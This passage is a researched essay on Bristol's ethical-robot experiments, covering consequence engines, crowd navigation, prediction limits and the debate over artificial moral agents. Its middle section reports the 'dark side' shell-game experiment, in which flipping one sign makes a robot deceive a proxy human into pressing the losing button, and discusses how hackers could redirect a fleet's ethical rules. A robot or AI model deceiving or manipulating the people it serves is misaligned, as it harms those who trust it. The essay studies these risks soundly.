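The home gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. People could not leave in the dark, so the home had to turn on the lights to evacuate them. The plan's total value was +9, but the principle ruled it out because the lights were a bad effect and also the means of escape. The program had applied the principle correctly. Dennis and Fisher had not foreseen the result, and the researchers who built the system could not agree on how to fix it.

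For this reason, Dennis and Fisher distinguished between proving that a program follows its rule and checking that the rule is the right one. They wrote that the NAO proofs had done only the first. To check the rule, engineers can take specific scenarios in which people agree on the answer and check that the program gives that answer. For example, they can check that the home always evacuates in a fire, by day or by night. In earlier work on a pilotless aircraft making an emergency landing, Dennis and Fisher had checked that it would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

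The right rule may also depend on the context, which the 2015 engine could not take into account. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues designed a system whose ethical rules change with the context, and used model checking to verify that the rules respect certain key values in every context (*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, 2021).

Someone still has to think of the scenarios. In *Evaluating Machine Ethics*, Dennis points out that the field has few standard examples and no widely accepted benchmarks, so it is hard to compare one group's ethical robot with another's.

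## Moving through crowds and the limits of prediction, 2018

The proofs assumed that the simulator's predictions were correct. Christian Blum, who had programmed the first e-puck rescues, tested the predictions in a busier setting with Winfield and Verena Hafner, Blum's doctoral supervisor in Berlin. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (Blum, Winfield and Hafner, 2018) describes how they sent a robot down a corridor where five others were moving. The robot had to reach the far end without getting close to the others, but did not have to rescue any of them.

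They had in mind robots that guide museum visitors or carry supplies around hospitals. These robots usually move slowly, flash lights and stop when something is near, so avoiding collisions depends largely on people staying alert. A robot that has to hurry through a crowd in an emergency needs to do more to avoid collisions itself.

### The corridor experiment

The corridor measured 2.2 metres by 1 metre. An e-puck with a consequence engine started near one end, with its goal 2 metres away. Five more e-pucks, the proxy humans, started at random positions and headings. They drove straight until their infrared sensors detected a wall or another robot, then turned away.

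The engine counted an action as safe only if no other robot came within 0.22 metres at any point in the simulation. Each action also had a base value, which was higher for spots nearer the goal. If the engine predicted a violation, it subtracted 100 times the largest base value from the action's score, so any safe action scored higher than every dangerous one.

For comparison, the researchers used a *reactive* controller, which responds to current sensor readings and predicts nothing. It drove the robot straight towards the goal and swerved only when something was a few centimetres away. The researchers tested both controllers from the same starting positions and swapped the six robots' roles at random, so that a quirk of one machine would not distort the results. They ran each controller 54 times on real robots and 88 times in simulation. The table gives the averages.

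| | Reactive, real | Engine, real | Reactive, simulated | Engine, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with another robot within 0.22 m | 25.20% | 2.05% | 22.33% | 0.35% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| Simulations per decision | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 8.6 |

On the real robots, the engine cut the share of time in danger to about a twelfth. The journey was 37% longer and took 61% more time, partly because the robot sometimes stopped to let others pass. Because of the extra time, the number of seconds in danger fell by a smaller proportion, but the change still works out to a large improvement, from about 4.9 seconds per journey to 0.6.

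Winfield wrote elsewhere that the violations fell to zero. That may describe the typical run, since a few bad runs could account for the entire 2.05%.

The engine had better information than the reactive robot. It received every robot's position from the motion-capture system, while the reactive robot could not have kept 22 centimetres away from the others because its sensors did not reach that far. The experiment did not include a third controller that had the same positions but no simulator and steered away from any robot that came too close. The results therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from prediction and how much from better information.

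### Measuring the reality gap

To test the simulator's accuracy, the researchers recorded the paths of six e-pucks as they drove around for 489 seconds. They had the simulator predict the same movements over various lengths of time and measured how far the predicted paths were from the real ones. They divided each error by the distance the robot had actually travelled.

The typical error grew steadily as predictions reached further ahead, even relative to the distance travelled. The relative error also looked large for very short predictions, but only because the researchers were dividing by tiny distances. Most of the growth probably came from the motion-capture system, whose coordinates were rotated by about 3° relative to the arena. This puts a wall one metre away about 5 centimetres out of place, almost a quarter of the safety distance, so simulated robots would have turned at the wrong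 spots.

The corridor results also show the gap between simulation and real hardware. In the simulated trials, where the same simulator both moved the robots and predicted their movements, the robot was in danger 0.35% of the time, compared with 2.05% on real hardware. The simulated figure is somewhat too favourable because the researchers discarded the 10–20% of simulated runs in which a robot got stuck on a wall or, rarely, on another robot. They suspected that this happened because the virtual infrared sensors responded too weakly.

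### Choosing what to simulate

As in 2014, the engine could simulate 30 actions every half second, each for 10 seconds. Blum and colleagues used three methods to get more out of this capacity.

The first was an *attention area* around the robot, smaller behind it than in front. The engine ignored any actions that led outside this area and any robots beyond it. A grid of 18 possible destinations covered the corridor, and on average about half were within the area. (Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018) gives the number of possible actions as 34.) The researchers set the area's size by trying it out in simulation. It worked for slow e-pucks, but someone running could cross such an area before the robot could respond.

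The second device varied the look-ahead for each action between 7.5 and 15 seconds. If an action turned out safe, the engine simulated it 50% further ahead the next time. If it turned out dangerous, the engine cut the look-ahead by 20% and immediately simulated the action again.

Suppose an action would bring another robot too close after 11 seconds. A 15-second simulation detects the danger, and so does a second one lasting 12 seconds. A third, lasting 9.6 seconds, shows no danger, so the action counts as safe for now. Together the three runs cover 36.6 seconds of simulated time. If the program always keeps shortening the simulation until the danger disappears or the length reaches the 7.5-second minimum, only dangers within 7.5 seconds can rule out an action. The longer simulations would then use computing time without changing any decision.

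The third technique was *depth-only search*. The simulated robot performed the same action for the whole look-ahead. The real robot could choose a new action every half second, so its path through the corridor was much more complicated than any path it had simulated.

### Why looking further ahead can backfire

A longer look-ahead seems safer, but in a corridor full of moving robots somebody will eventually come too close, whatever the robot does.

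Suppose each action has an 80% chance of staying clear of other robots in any 5-second period, and treat the periods as independent. The chance of staying clear for 10 seconds is 64%. For 30 seconds it is 26%, and for a minute 7%. With nine actions to choose from, the robot would find about six that looked safe over 10 seconds, but on average fewer than one that looked safe over a minute. (The 80% is illustrative.)

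Blum and colleagues concluded that a robot looking infinitely far ahead would be "effectively paralyzed". Under their scoring rule, it might do something worse and head for the far end as if the corridor were empty. If every action gets the same penalty, the ranking again depends only on the base values. The robot would be paralysed only if it rejected dangerous actions outright.

Depth-only search makes the problem worse because the simulated robot drives to a spot and waits there while others approach, although the real robot would have moved away. A danger 40 seconds away is a weak reason to reject an action that the robot will reconsider in half a second. Blum and colleagues suggested giving less weight to dangers further in the future. If the penalty shrank by 10% for every second of delay, a danger 10 seconds away would count about a third as much as an immediate one.

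How far ahead a robot should predict also depends on the situation. In *Anticipation and Attention in Robot Control*, Johansson (2009) found this in experiments with small robots at Lund University in Sweden. A system that ignored it could perform worse even when it predicted further ahead.

In *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to keep adjusting how far ahead it predicts, depending on whether the pedestrians it can see tend to make way for others. Compared with the best existing methods, their system had half as many collisions, reached its goal 19% faster and succeeded 6.8% more often. These gains can't all be credited to the adjustable prediction, because the robot also kept a greater distance from people it judged uncooperative.

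### The cost of planning several steps

Depth-only search cannot find a plan such as "wait behind this person, then overtake on the left" or the rescue plan "stop the faster person, then the slower one". To find such plans, the engine would have to simulate sequences of actions, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly.

With 30 actions available at each step, there are 900 two-step plans (30 × 30) and 27,000 three-step plans (30 × 30 × 30). The table below gives the computing times if each plan takes 10 seconds of simulated time and the simulator runs at 600 times real time. The last two columns show the effect of an attention area that leaves nine actions per step.

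| Steps in the plan | Plans, 30 actions per step | Computing time | Plans, 9 actions per step | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 s | 9 | 0.15 s |
| 2 | 900 | 15 s | 81 | 1.35 s |
| 3 | 27,000 | 450 s | 729 | 12.15 s |

The reactive robot could have crossed the corridor about 23 times in 450 seconds. Even with nine actions, a two-step search would take nearly three times the half second available.

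The program could save time by simulating the shared beginnings of plans only once. With two steps of 5 seconds each, it would simulate 30 first steps and 900 second steps, a total of 4,650 simulated seconds. Computing them would take 7.75 seconds instead of 15, which is still far too long.

Blum and colleagues pointed out that several computers could share the simulations. Thirty laptops like theirs could search all the two-step plans in half a second, but three-step plans would need 900 laptops and four-step plans 27,000. Adding more robots to the corridor adds much less computation, because Stage handles large numbers of simple robots efficiently. Plan length is therefore a much bigger obstacle than crowd size, at least when everyone in the crowd behaves simply.

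The simplest remedy is a shorter list of actions, but it works only if the list includes the right ones. Five targets, as in the NAO experiments, give only 25 two-step plans, which would take about 0.4 seconds to run if each simulated 10 seconds. Blum and colleagues suggested sampling possible futures at random instead of trying them all. They did not test this, and described the growth in the number of plans as a big open question.

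### Two robots that predict each other

Only one robot made predictions in the corridor experiment, but both robots had a consequence engine in the *pedestrian experiment*. Mathias Schmerling of the Humboldt University adapted Blum's program for it, and Chen Yang, one of Winfield's master's students, later updated the program. Johansson and Balkenius had earlier made two robots swap places, and found in *An Experimental Study of Anticipation in Simple Robot Navigation* that anticipating the other robot's behaviour could be an advantage.

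The two robots approached each other head-on, and each used a ballistic model of the other. Winfield wanted to know whether they would sometimes do the awkward "dance" of two pedestrians who step the same way, then both step back. They did so in one of the five runs that Winfield reported in the 2018 paper on theory of mind. It happens like this:

1. Each robot predicts that the other will drive straight on and that they will collide.
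2. Usually one turns first. The other detects the new heading at its next update, finds the way clear and drives past.
3. Occasionally both turn at the same time toward the same side of the corridor. They are now on a collision course again.
4. Each predicts that the other will keep its new heading, so both turn back.

One dance in five runs is very little evidence of how often dances happen. Even if the true rate were only 5%, five runs would include at least one dance about 23% of the time. Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018) puts the rate at between one in five and one in ten. Those results came from simulated robots, and Yang had got the experiment working on real e-pucks only that week. In the example Winfield showed, each robot turned five times before they got past each other.

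Winfield did not yet know how the robots escaped. Blum and colleagues had predicted the problem and argued that noise would probably break the symmetry, as it had in the rescue of two proxies. As with dithering, the robots had no memory of their last decision, so neither could learn from the first failed sidestep that the other was also trying to avoid it.

Winfield interpreted the dance as a demonstration of *false beliefs*, because each robot's model wrongly predicted that the other would continue straight ahead. This is a modest sense of the term. Stricter definitions of theory of mind require a robot to represent the other as believing something, which neither robot did.

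Having each robot simulate the other's consequence engine instead would take a great deal of computing. During a 10-second simulation, the other robot would make 20 decisions, each needing 300 seconds of simulated time. That adds 6,000 simulated seconds to each of the first robot's 30 actions, for a total of 180,000, which would take five minutes to compute for one half-second decision. The simulated engine would also still use a ballistic model of the first robot, so the original mistake would recur inside the simulation. A rule such as "always pass on the right" would need almost no computing, but both robots would have to follow it.

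### From proxy humans to people

The simulator ran the same control program as the proxies, so the robot could predict how they would bounce off walls and swerve around each other more precisely than anyone can predict people's movements. Blum and colleagues listed this among the experiment's limitations, and thought people in a museum would be especially hard to predict. In the experiment's defence, they cited research in which simple rules reproduced the movements of pedestrians on a sidewalk and of panicking crowds. They compared the proxies to people absorbed in their phones.

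The corridor was also less crowded than it looks. An e-puck is about 7 centimetres wide. If a person is about half a metre wide, the corridor scales up to a hall 15 metres long and 7 metres wide, in which a robot tries to stay 1.5 metres from each of five people. The hall would have roughly one person for every 20 square metres.

Later experiments with real people give the ballistic model some support. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (2023), Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa tested a self-balancing robot among people in a laboratory. The robot was no safer or more efficient when it used a state-of-the-art neural network to predict people's movements than when it assumed that each person would keep moving at a constant velocity.

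*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse. Pairs carried blocks around a cramped workspace to build towers while a robot crossed their paths. Each pair worked with five versions of the robot, ranging from one that ignored people to one with a neural network. The usual measure of prediction accuracy, the average distance between predicted and actual positions, did not reliably show how well the robot would navigate or what people would think of it.

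A better forecast of where people will walk may not help a robot much, partly because people respond to the robot. In a dense crowd, there may be no free path until somebody makes room. A robot that predicts each person's movement separately, and allows for a growing range of places each might go, soon finds every route blocked and stops. Engineers call this the *freezing robot problem*. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) argues that even a perfect forecast of each individual would not solve it if the robot had no model of how it and the people around it cooperate.

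Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this over 488 runs in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, reported in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. Their robot predicted its own path and other people's together, assuming that everyone would help to avoid collisions. A planner without this assumption behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A reactive controller failed above 0.55 people per square metre, about eleven times the density in the scaled-up corridor. The cooperative robot did about as well as a person steering it by remote control, at densities close to 0.8 people per square metre according to a later article on the trials, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015).

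An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how the crowd behaved. The robot also wore a sun hat, because people had hardly noticed an earlier version.

However, Stratton and colleagues found that participants often did not make way in return when the robot made way for them, and that predictors which assumed cooperation did no better than simpler ones. This result and the cafeteria result may both be right, since people in a cafeteria have room to step aside and can take their time, while people with a task to finish in a tight space may expect the robot to move. In the Michigan and Toulouse trials, when the robot navigated more efficiently, it often made participants slower and less comfortable.

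Robots can now work without the overhead tracking that the e-pucks needed. In the *HiCrowd* (2026) trials, a robot with its own front-facing camera crossed a busy science museum 20 times during a holiday, often with about ten people to avoid. It had no significant collisions or freezing, though it moved only while a supervisor held its handle.

The robots in these studies try to stay out of people's way. A rescue robot has to block someone's path, so it depends even more on knowing how that person will respond. A wrong prediction in the corridor usually led to a detour or a brief violation of the robot's safety distance, but in a rescue it could lead to the person's death.

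## The same machinery put to harmful use, and the case against building it, 2016–2025

Better predictions of what people will do would make a rescue robot more useful, but also more dangerous in the wrong hands. In 2014 the broadcaster Justin Webb asked Winfield on the radio programme *Today* whether someone who could make an ethical robot could also make an unethical one. Winfield (2016) wrote in *The Dark side of Ethical Robots* that the answer was yes, though he hadn't realised at the time how easy it would be.

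### A shell game with two buttons

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and you bet on which. Suppose you have a robot assistant, Walter, with X-ray vision. Walter can point to the right cup and stop you when you reach for a wrong one. To do that, it needs to predict your choice, predict how you will respond to its pointing, and represent that you don't want to lose money.

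In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) replaced the cups with two large buttons on the floor of their NAO arena. A robot pressed a button by walking onto it. The correct button stood for a reward and the wrong one for a penalty. The researchers told the ethical robot, but not the proxy human, which button was correct. They also chose in advance which button the proxy human would walk toward first.

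About once a second, the ethical layer compared five actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. It inferred the proxy's goal from the direction the proxy was moving, and assumed that the proxy would go wherever the robot pointed. It then scored each robot's final position with the S-shaped curve from the earlier NAO experiments, this time using the distance from the wrong button.

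Vanderelst and Winfield combined these scores in three ways:

- The *ethical* robot used only the human's score.
- The *competitive* robot used only its own score.
- The *aggressive* robot used the human's score with a minus sign in front.

In each version, the layer imposed the action with the highest total if that total exceeded the lowest by more than 0.2. The three versions differed in a single line of code. The researchers ran each one three times with the proxy starting toward the correct button and three times with it starting toward the wrong one, for 18 runs in all.

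| Robot | Proxy starts toward the correct button | Proxy starts toward the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Does nothing, and the proxy wins | Points to the correct button, and the proxy switches |
| Competitive | Walks to the correct button and blocks the proxy | Walks to the correct button and leaves the proxy to lose |
| Aggressive | Points to the wrong button, and the proxy switches | Does nothing, and the proxy loses |

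(Winfield's blog post has the competitive robot heading for the wrong button in the second case, but the paths plotted in the paper lead to the correct one.)

### The proxy heads for the wrong button

The scoring formula shows where these choices came from. Suppose the buttons are 2 metres apart, the robot is standing midway between them, and the proxy is walking toward the wrong one. If the robot walks there too, assume it arrives first and the proxy stops half a metre away. (The distances are illustrative.)

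| Robot's action | Where the proxy ends up | Ethical total | Competitive total | Aggressive total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Wrong button | 0.076 | 0.9994 | −0.076 |
| Walk to correct button | Wrong button | 0.076 | 1.0000 | −0.076 |
| Walk to wrong button | 0.5 m from wrong button | 0.924 | 0.076 | −0.924 |
| Point to correct button | Correct button | 1.000 | 0.9994 | −1.000 |
| Point to wrong button | Wrong button | 0.076 | 0.9994 | −0.076 |

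The ethical robot points to the correct button, which scores slightly better than blocking the way to the wrong one.

The competitive robot walks to the correct button, but doing so scores less than a thousandth of a point more than standing still. The formula counts only distance from the wrong button and gives no points for pressing the right one. The robot is avoiding a penalty, and it wins the game because the correct button happens to be the farthest place it can go.

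Three actions tie at −0.076 for the aggressive robot. The real robot did nothing, and Vanderelst and Winfield do not explain how the program broke the tie. If the program had picked the second action, the robot would have walked to the correct button and looked competitive.

The aggressive robot's behaviour is clearer when the proxy starts toward the correct button. Pointing to the wrong one then scores −0.076 and every other action scores about −1, so the minus sign alone produces the deception. (This robot predicts the human's losses just as accurately as the ethical one does, which matters for the question of empathy.)

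The deception worked every time because the researchers had programmed the proxy to follow the robot's advice. A person who lost money by trusting Walter would probably stop trusting it after a round or two. Vanderelst and Winfield expected real misconduct to be much subtler than in the experiment.

### From a minus sign to driverless cars

Vanderelst and Winfield called their result "hardly surprising", since helping and harming someone take the same abilities. But they drew a strong conclusion from it, that there are serious doubts about the wisdom of putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all. Their argument goes roughly like this:

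1. To protect people, a robot has to predict what will happen to them and represent which outcomes are bad for them.
2. Anyone who wants to exploit or hurt those people can use the same predictions, and the better the robot's understanding of people, the more useful it is for this.
3. When a robot's ethics consist of a few explicit rules, a small change to the rules redirects everything else the robot can do.
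4. Nobody can guarantee that such a change will never happen.
5. In a machine that can kill, the harm from one such change could outweigh the good the rules do.

The experiment supports the first three steps, at least for one program. The last two are judgements about security and how much is at stake.

For the fourth step, Vanderelst and Winfield considered three ways a robot's ethics might go wrong. One was that a manufacturer might build in unethical behaviour for profit, as Volkswagen did in its diesel emissions scandal. They saw no technical remedy for this, though damage to a company's reputation is a deterrent, and standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, might help. Another was that a user or technician might choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose, so they recommended that robots have no adjustable ethics settings.

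They were most worried about hacking, and imagined someone altering the rules of an entire fleet of driverless cars. Encryption would help, and so would a secure server that checks a robot's rules before the robot may use them, but neither would stop an attacker determined enough to steal the keys.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) proposed disabling the whole robot if a check failed. The 2018 version of the paper instead proposed disabling only the ethical rules and letting the robot carry on without them. That seems better for a car in traffic, provided its ordinary safety systems are good enough for it to drive without the ethical layer.

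### Can't any robot be misprogrammed?

One reply is that this is true of every machine. The philosopher Erica Neely made a related point in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019). She wrote that almost any object can be misused, and that we don't make all objects light just because someone could drop a heavy one out of a window on to a person's head.

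Vanderelst and Winfield accepted that attackers can hack driverless cars that have no explicit ethical rules, but thought it would be far harder to turn such cars into weapons. Explicit rules put a robot's behaviour under the control of a few lines of code, which Winfield later called "a single point of vulnerability".

This answer is convincing for a robot that has no model of people, such as the reactive robot in the corridor experiment, which had little ability that anyone could misuse. The answer is less convincing for driverless cars, which have to predict where pedestrians will go and rate hitting them as very bad, whether or not their engineers call this ethics. The corridor robot with the consequence engine did much the same, although it had no rule about rescuing anyone. The danger that Vanderelst and Winfield identified comes from combining predictions about people with a score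 that ranks outcomes, and a car would still combine them without an ethical layer.

An ethical layer adds some risk because it can make a robot act without being told to. The NAO could point, block and leave its route, and each of these actions gave it another way to do harm.

Keeping the rules in one place also made the proofs about the NAO's ethical layer possible. Spreading them through the whole robot would make them harder to alter but also harder to check.

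Some readers of Winfield's blog suggested safeguards against such misuse. One proposed a separate processor, wired directly into the motor controls, that would shut the motors down whenever it predicted harm to a human. That might stop a car from driving at someone, but it wouldn't have stopped the aggressive NAO, which made the proxy lose by raising an arm or standing still. Another reader, Marius Stücheli, suggested linking the robot's ethical evaluation of an action to its check on whether the action would work, so that reversing one would also spoil the other. Nobody has reported testing either idea on the NAOs.

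The fifth step depends on how much the ethical layer adds to the existing risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the layer saves 10 lives a year that a fleet's ordinary safety systems would not, and that a successful attack on it would kill 1,000 people. It is then worth having only if it raises the yearly chance of such an attack by less than one percentage point. Vanderelst and Winfield estimated neither the benefit nor the added risk, so their argument is a reason for caution but does not show how large the danger is.

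### Winfield changes his mind

In his 2025 talk, Winfield said he had thought a moral machine was impossible until 2014, but he had changed his mind slightly earlier. In *Ethical robots*, published on Robohub in November 2013, he recalled writing in an introductory book two years before that robots cannot be ethical. He said he had since "completely changed" his mind. The change was slow, and he thanked Michael Fisher, who had kept arguing that the question deserved serious thought. The main hazard he discussed was that people might feel that such robots should have rights. He thought the benefits far outweighed the hazards and that researchers should try to build ethical robots.

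In 2016, Winfield still advocated building ethical robots. In a video described in the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016), he asked whether we have a moral duty to build a robot with even minimal ethics if we can. He did not think such a robot needed to be sentient, and called it an "ethical zombie" because its ethical behaviour comes only from its programming.

The shell game did not change his view at first. The 2016 version of the paper advocated ethical robots but also called for laws to prevent their misuse. That August he wrote on his blog that the benefits "far outweigh the risks", and that with driverless cars "we may have no choice".

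By February 2018 Winfield had doubts, writing "Now I'm not so sure" in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*. The experiment and its scoring rules were the same as those he had described in 2016. The new version of the paper added the discussion of manufacturers, settings and hackers, and reached the opposite conclusion about safety-critical robots. Winfield already knew about the risk but now gave it more weight.

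He continued to defend the research. In 2019 he described it as a scientific attempt to find out whether a computer can model moral behaviour, and said he was still sceptical about using the results in the real world.

Winfield's 2025 talk was about how to make an ethical robot "and why we probably shouldn't", in the words of its title. He said that no real-world ethical robots existed and that there were unlikely to be any for some years. He considered it much more urgent to work on how people should design and use robots than on how robots should behave. In line with that view, he discussed new standards for ethics and transparency in robotics on Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026).

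### Whether to build artificial moral agents

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen made the best-known argument for building ethical robots in their 2009 book on moral machines. According to Winfield, they conclude, with qualifications, that we have a moral imperative to try. Winfield argued similarly in 2013 that if robots are going to work among people anyway, the alternative to ethical robots is amoral ones, and deciding to build those is also a moral choice.

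In the same month that Winfield announced his doubts, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argued in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* that the reasons for wanting such agents were weak. They used the term *artificial moral agent* to mean a robot that reasons about moral situations without direct input from a human. They said little about hacking such machines, but called for a moratorium on selling robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills.

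One of those reasons is that such robots are inevitable, because machines increasingly work in situations where lives are at stake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied with the example of Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but a human operator makes the decision. Another reason is that moral reasoning would stop robots from hurting people. They pointed out that lawn mowers can hurt people too, and that the solution was to put a guard over the blades.

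They also doubted that a robot could reliably recognise misuse. Their example is a car that refuses to start for a driver who has been drinking, when that driver might be a woman escaping from a violent partner.

They would probably put a fence around the hole the woman is walking toward. A fence is cheap and nobody can reprogram it, but someone has to know about the hole beforehand, and in emergencies often nobody does. The comparison with lawn mowers is also imperfect, because a lawn mower's guard protects people from the mower itself, while a rescue robot deals with a danger it did not create.

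Poulsen and colleagues replied the following year. The eight contributors, who included Winfield and the Andersons, answered separately because they disagreed on many points.

Fabio Fossa, a philosopher, thought Corti was a poor counterexample because it only supports a human decision. He argued that if a task requires moral judgement when people do it, fully automating the task hands that judgement to the machine as well. That leaves three options for driverless cars: forbid them, ignore the moral side of driving, or build some sensitivity to it into the car. He preferred the third. He also described a robot carer that keeps feeding a patient who is of sound mind and has decided to stop eating. Many people would think this wrong even if the robot didn't physically hurt her.

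The Andersons objected to reducing ethics to the prevention of harm. A robot looking after a child might be right to push him over, and hurt him a little, to keep him from running in front of a car. In Winfield's collision beside the hole, a smaller harm likewise prevents a greater one. But the Andersons would not let machines act on their own where there is no consensus about what is right.

Winfield agreed with the critics that explicit ethical agents were not inevitable, but he thought a moratorium was premature because companies had not begun to develop them. He rejected the suggestion that his robots were merely safe, arguing that the intention behind an act makes it ethical and that a robot can embody its designers' good intentions. That argument seems too broad, since the people who design sensors for lift doors also have good intentions. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom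 Winfield cited on Robohub (2015), offered a more modest defence that may be better. After reading the Bristol group's paper, she concluded that the robot could legitimately be called ethical in a limited sense, because it implements a consequentialist view of ethics.

Winfield also doubted that ethical rules would make the public trust robots. He thought it would help more if an elderly person could ask her care robot "what would you do if I fell down?" and get a plain answer.

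According to Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar Ron Chrisley Against Ethical Robots*, the cognitive scientist Ron Chrisley makes a more basic objection. He argues that AI systems will not be able to have obligations for the foreseeable future, so having them reason about their own obligations is no solution. This objection largely doesn't apply to the Bristol robots, because they compare predicted harms using a rule that people gave them, and those people are still obliged to choose a good rule.

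All eight contributors to the 2019 reply considered the research worthwhile, and it has continued. *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here* (Scallan, 2026) covers a tutorial on formal ethical agents and robots.

The two sides agree most about robots with narrow jobs. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, another of the eight, thought that a robot with a limited task needs no moral reasoning of its own, just as a cash machine gives people the right money without a principle of honesty in its program. Adam Poulsen wanted care robots to adapt to each patient's values, but only within fixed safety limits. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls but locks them again if the user is about to hit someone. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept most of that design, though they would call it safe rather than moral. The disagreement is harder to settle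 for robots that move freely and meet situations their designers did not foresee. Rosas thought such robots would need moral reasoning, but the broad knowledge of people this requires would also make them the most dangerous robots if someone turned them against their users.

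## Does predicting harm amount to empathy? 2018–2026

The Bristol robots could calculate very little about people beyond where a proxy human would be in a few seconds and how close that was to a hole. Winfield nevertheless argued in 2018 that such robots have a simple *artificial theory of mind*, because they predict what they and others will do. He noticed this only afterwards, and the group had not designed any of the experiments to test it. Theory of mind overlaps with cognitive empathy, so his claim raises the question of how much empathy, if any, these robots have.

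### Two ways to simulate someone else

Winfield described two designs. In the first, the robot simulates itself with a copy of its own control program and predicts everyone else with a simple rule, such as the ballistic model. In the second, the robot runs its whole consequence engine again for the other agent, as if that agent were another copy of the robot. Winfield regarded the second design as pure simulation theory and the first as a hybrid.

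The rescue robots and the two robots that sometimes did the pedestrian "dance" all use the simple rule, so they do not put themselves in anyone's place. Their programs treat the woman with the phone much like a rolling ball that swerves around obstacles.

The copying design would be poor at rescuing people on its own, although it sounds closer to empathy. The ethical e-puck's simulator includes the hole, so the robot drives around it. If the robot simulated the woman as a copy of itself, it would predict that she would also avoid the hole, and it would let her fall. To predict the fall, it would have to simulate her using what she knows instead of its own information.

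### Working out a goal from a detour

Vanderelst and Winfield used the copying design in an experiment on imitation. From about the age of two, children can imitate what someone is trying to do, not just the movements. To do the same, a robot has to work out which parts of a demonstration matter.

In the experiment, one robot watched another travel to a goal and then took its turn. The observing robot simulated the actions it would need to reach each goal the other might have had, and compared them with the other robot's actual movements. The researchers ran three versions of the experiment, three times each.

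| What the demonstrator did | What the observer inferred | What the observer did |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to its goal | Only the final position mattered | Went straight there |
| Made a detour, although the direct route was clear | The detour was part of the goal | Made the detour too |
| Made a detour because an obstacle blocked the direct route | Only the final position mattered | Went straight there |

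This goes further than the ballistic model. The observer interpreted a detour differently depending on whether the demonstrator could have gone straight.

The method worked partly because the two robots were alike. If a person walked around a wet patch that the robot could not detect, the same reasoning would lead the robot to treat the detour as something the person wanted. Winfield acknowledged that all his experiments used robots of the same type, and that a robot may have to predict someone very different from itself.

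### Robots that tell each other stories

Winfield also proposed robots that narrate their simulations, though only as a thought experiment. A consequence engine normally discards a simulation after using it, but a robot could put it into words instead. "If I had turned left I would have collided with a wall" would be a small piece of fiction, and "I turned right and reached my goal" would be history. A second robot of the same type could convert such a sentence back into actions and run them in its own simulator, which Winfield compared to imagining the story.

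*Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) credits the late psychologist Richard Gregory with inspiring these "Storybots". He had said that the group would really be onto something when its robots started telling each other stories.

Winfield also had a practical use in mind. A care robot may have a model of the elderly person it looks after, while she doesn't understand how it works or misunderstands it. If she could ask "why did you just do that?", the robot could rerun its last simulation and explain, for instance, that it had turned left to avoid bumping into her.

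The proposal would probably help her understand the robot more than it would help the robot understand her. The two storytelling robots have the same simulator and attach the same meaning to every word, so the thought experiment leaves out much of what makes another person hard to understand.

### What Winfield concedes

Winfield thought the work demonstrated several components of theory of mind, but he conceded a good deal:

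- The robots do not know about minds, and arguably do not know about anything.
- They have no feelings and do not model anyone else's.
- None of them would pass the well-known tests that the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff gave to a chimpanzee.
- They model themselves much better than they model others. (Winfield replied that people also use very simple models of strangers on a sidewalk.)

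He still maintained that a robot can have a machine equivalent of simple beliefs, desires and intentions. One of his examples was the belief that another agent is moving toward danger and must therefore be unaware of it. In the rescue experiments, however, the programmers had set the robot to assume by default that anyone heading toward the hole was unaware of it. The robot did not infer this from the proxy's behaviour.

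### A woman who means to climb in

Suppose a second woman is walking toward the hole. She is an engineer who opened it an hour ago to repair a pipe, and she is about to climb down a ladder.

The e-puck's model predicts the engineer's path about as well as it predicts the path of the woman with the phone. In both cases the simulated woman ends up in the hole, which gets a danger rating of 10, so the robot goes to intercept the engineer too. The NAO's program also estimates where a person is heading. It could correctly identify the hole as the engineer's destination, and the robot would then try to stop her for that reason.

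With the "danger!" exchange, the robot would let her continue after she answered, but it would still have no information about what she was doing there.

This kind of rescue requires a forecast of where someone's body will go. That forecast is not enough for cognitive empathy, because it is the same for the two women even though they differ in what they perceive, believe and want.

### What she can see

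A robot built at the MIT Media Lab could take into account what a person could see. In *Manipulating Mental States Through Physical Action*, Gray and Breazeal (2014) had it play a hiding game against a human. Each player had a football and a cylinder and had to carry one of them to a goal area that the other player could not see. The human won if both played the same object, and the robot won if the objects differed. The robot went first and always played the cylinder, so it needed to hide its choice from the human.

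It planned its turn as follows:

1. When the robot detects a person, it starts a second copy of its own program for keeping track of objects.
2. It gives this copy only the information that would be visible from the person's position. The copy records a cup on the table, for example, only if the person appears to have seen it there.
3. A simulated robot tries out actions faster than real time, while the copy keeps track of what the person would see.
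4. The search stops when a series of actions leaves the copy in the desired state, such as one that includes the football in the robot's hand but not the cylinder.

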